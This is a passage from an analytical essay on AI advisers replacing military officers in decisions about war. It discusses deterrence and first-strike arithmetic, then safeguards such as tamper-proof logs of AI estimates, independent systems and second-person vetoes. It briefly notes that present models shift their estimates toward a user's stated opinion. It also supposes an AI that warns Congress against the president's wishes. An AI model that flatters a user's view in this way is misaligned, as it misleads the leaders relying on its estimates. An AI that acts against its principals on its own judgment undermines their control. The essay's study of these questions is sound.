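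An AI that warned Congress when the president did not want it to would restrain her more, but it would no longer be obedient. It would also be open to Feaver's objection to disobedient officers, that they take over a decision voters gave to someone else. Developers can therefore build candour into an obedient AI, but most of the political restraint that officers provide would have to come from rules about who else may see the AI's advice.

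### What a rival would believe

If a rival government thinks that nobody will talk the leader out of carrying out her threats, it will find them more believable and may give way without a fight. Reluctant officers can weaken a threat. In February 2026, Iran's leaders could read that the top American general had doubts about attacking their country, and this may have encouraged them to hold out. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a somewhat warlike leader also gets better terms.

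But a rival that expects an attack may strike first. If it values the outcomes as the general did in the earlier first-strike example (−4 for striking first, −10 for being attacked), it will strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 40 percent. Suppose it believed that cautious generals kept the chance at 30 percent, and it raises its estimate to 50 percent when they are removed. It would then strike, so a change that looked like a gain in strength would have caused a war.

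Whether the rival gives way or attacks depends on what it expects to happen if it concedes. Suppose it would lose 2 by conceding. Conceding is better than striking first only if it thinks the chance of being attacked anyway is below 20 percent, because at 20 percent the concession and the remaining risk add up to a loss of 4, the same as striking first. The leader therefore has to convince the rival that she will stop once she has what she asked for. Without officers who would object to a second demand, her threat is more believable but her promise to stop is less so, and states' inability to make believable promises is one of the two main reasons Fearon gives for why they fight. Applying his theory to AI advisers is an inference, but it suggests that removing restraint would help most in disputes that a single concession can settle, and do most harm where each concession weakens the rival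 for the next round.

All of this depends on the rival knowing that AI has replaced the officers. The dismissal of a general is public, but outsiders cannot see how much weight a president gives to software. A government could boast that its forces would carry out any order instantly, or keep officers in uniform at press conferences long after they had stopped influencing decisions. A rival that cannot tell how much influence officers still have might misjudge the president in either direction.

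### What advisory designs could keep

A government could use AI for its honesty or speed and still preserve some of the restraint that officers provide. One minimal rule, from Deeks, is that states should not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate. A government can test whether a machine recognises aircraft more accurately than people do, but it has too few cases to test whether a machine better predicts who will win a war. Under Deeks's rule, it should therefore keep people as advisers.

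**Recorded dissent.** An AI system could record its estimate before the president gives her own view, and store it where she cannot change it. The estimate should come first because present models shift towards an opinion that a user states. Sarah Logan observes that governments considering war have traditionally produced papers that investigators could later use to hold leaders to account, and worries that AI will replace part of that record with something nobody can explain. A log of estimates would restore some of the record. Britain's official inquiry into the invasion of Iraq relied on such papers to conclude that force had not been a last resort, but it reported 13 years after the invasion. For the log to restrain a president in time, somebody else, such as a legislative committee, must be able to read it before she acts. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body whose members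 would accept responsibility for decisions that AI had shaped, which would at least give particular people a reason to read the log carefully.

**Independent estimates.** Erskine and Miller expect different agencies to build their own systems, and worry that a president will face competing machine advice in a crisis. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which cooperate badly. Yet disagreement between their systems could be useful, as it was when Roosevelt compared American war plans with British ones. Suppose each of three systems has a one in five chance of being far too optimistic. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are too optimistic is about 10 percent. If all three run on the same underlying model and share its errors, the chance stays at 20 percent, and their agreement adds no information. Even with independent systems, there is a 49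 percent chance that at least one is too optimistic, which is a problem if the president may choose the estimate she likes best. Using several systems is therefore a safeguard only if they really differ and the president has to see all their estimates and show them to others.

The president could also get a second opinion by keeping her officers and consulting an AI of her own. Brooks suggests that civilians who cannot follow the military's machine-assisted advice may turn to machine advisers themselves. In Feaver's terms, this would make padded estimates easier to detect while preserving the general's right to object. It could also leave civilians and officers with conflicting advice from two systems that neither side can explain. Brooks expects officers to resist if they think machines threaten their profession, and recalls that General Ridgway campaigned against Eisenhower's nuclear strategy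 because he feared it would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war.

Many governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision. These promises rule out a launch by a machine alone, but they don't restrain a leader, because she can be that human. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear attack. Erskine and Miller add that a leader may end up merely approving what a system recommends.

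A rule could replace the restraint of cautious officers only if it required the agreement of a second person whom the leader could not immediately dismiss. In the invented model, a leader with neutral AI chooses war in 50 percent of crises. If the second person refused a fifth of those wars, the share would fall to 40 percent, the same as with cautious officers. Such a rule has an advantage over ordinary military advice because the second person can block a war but cannot push the leader into one, so even an officer who favoured force would add no wars.

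However, the second person could also block a war that the country needs to fight. A general in that role would have a formal veto over elected leaders, which no American officer has today, and Feaver's "right to be wrong" is an argument against giving him one. A group of ministers or legislators would have a better claim to the veto, but they would know less about the operation and might belong to the leader's party.

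Any such rule would also need an exception for an attack already under way, and leaders would be tempted to describe many crises that way. To limit the damage, governments could follow Benjamin Zala's recommendation to restrict what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and give priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an incoming attack or checking that other states are keeping arms control agreements. A government could then move its ships and aircraft out of danger at once on a warning alone, but require a second person's agreement before they fired on another state's territory.
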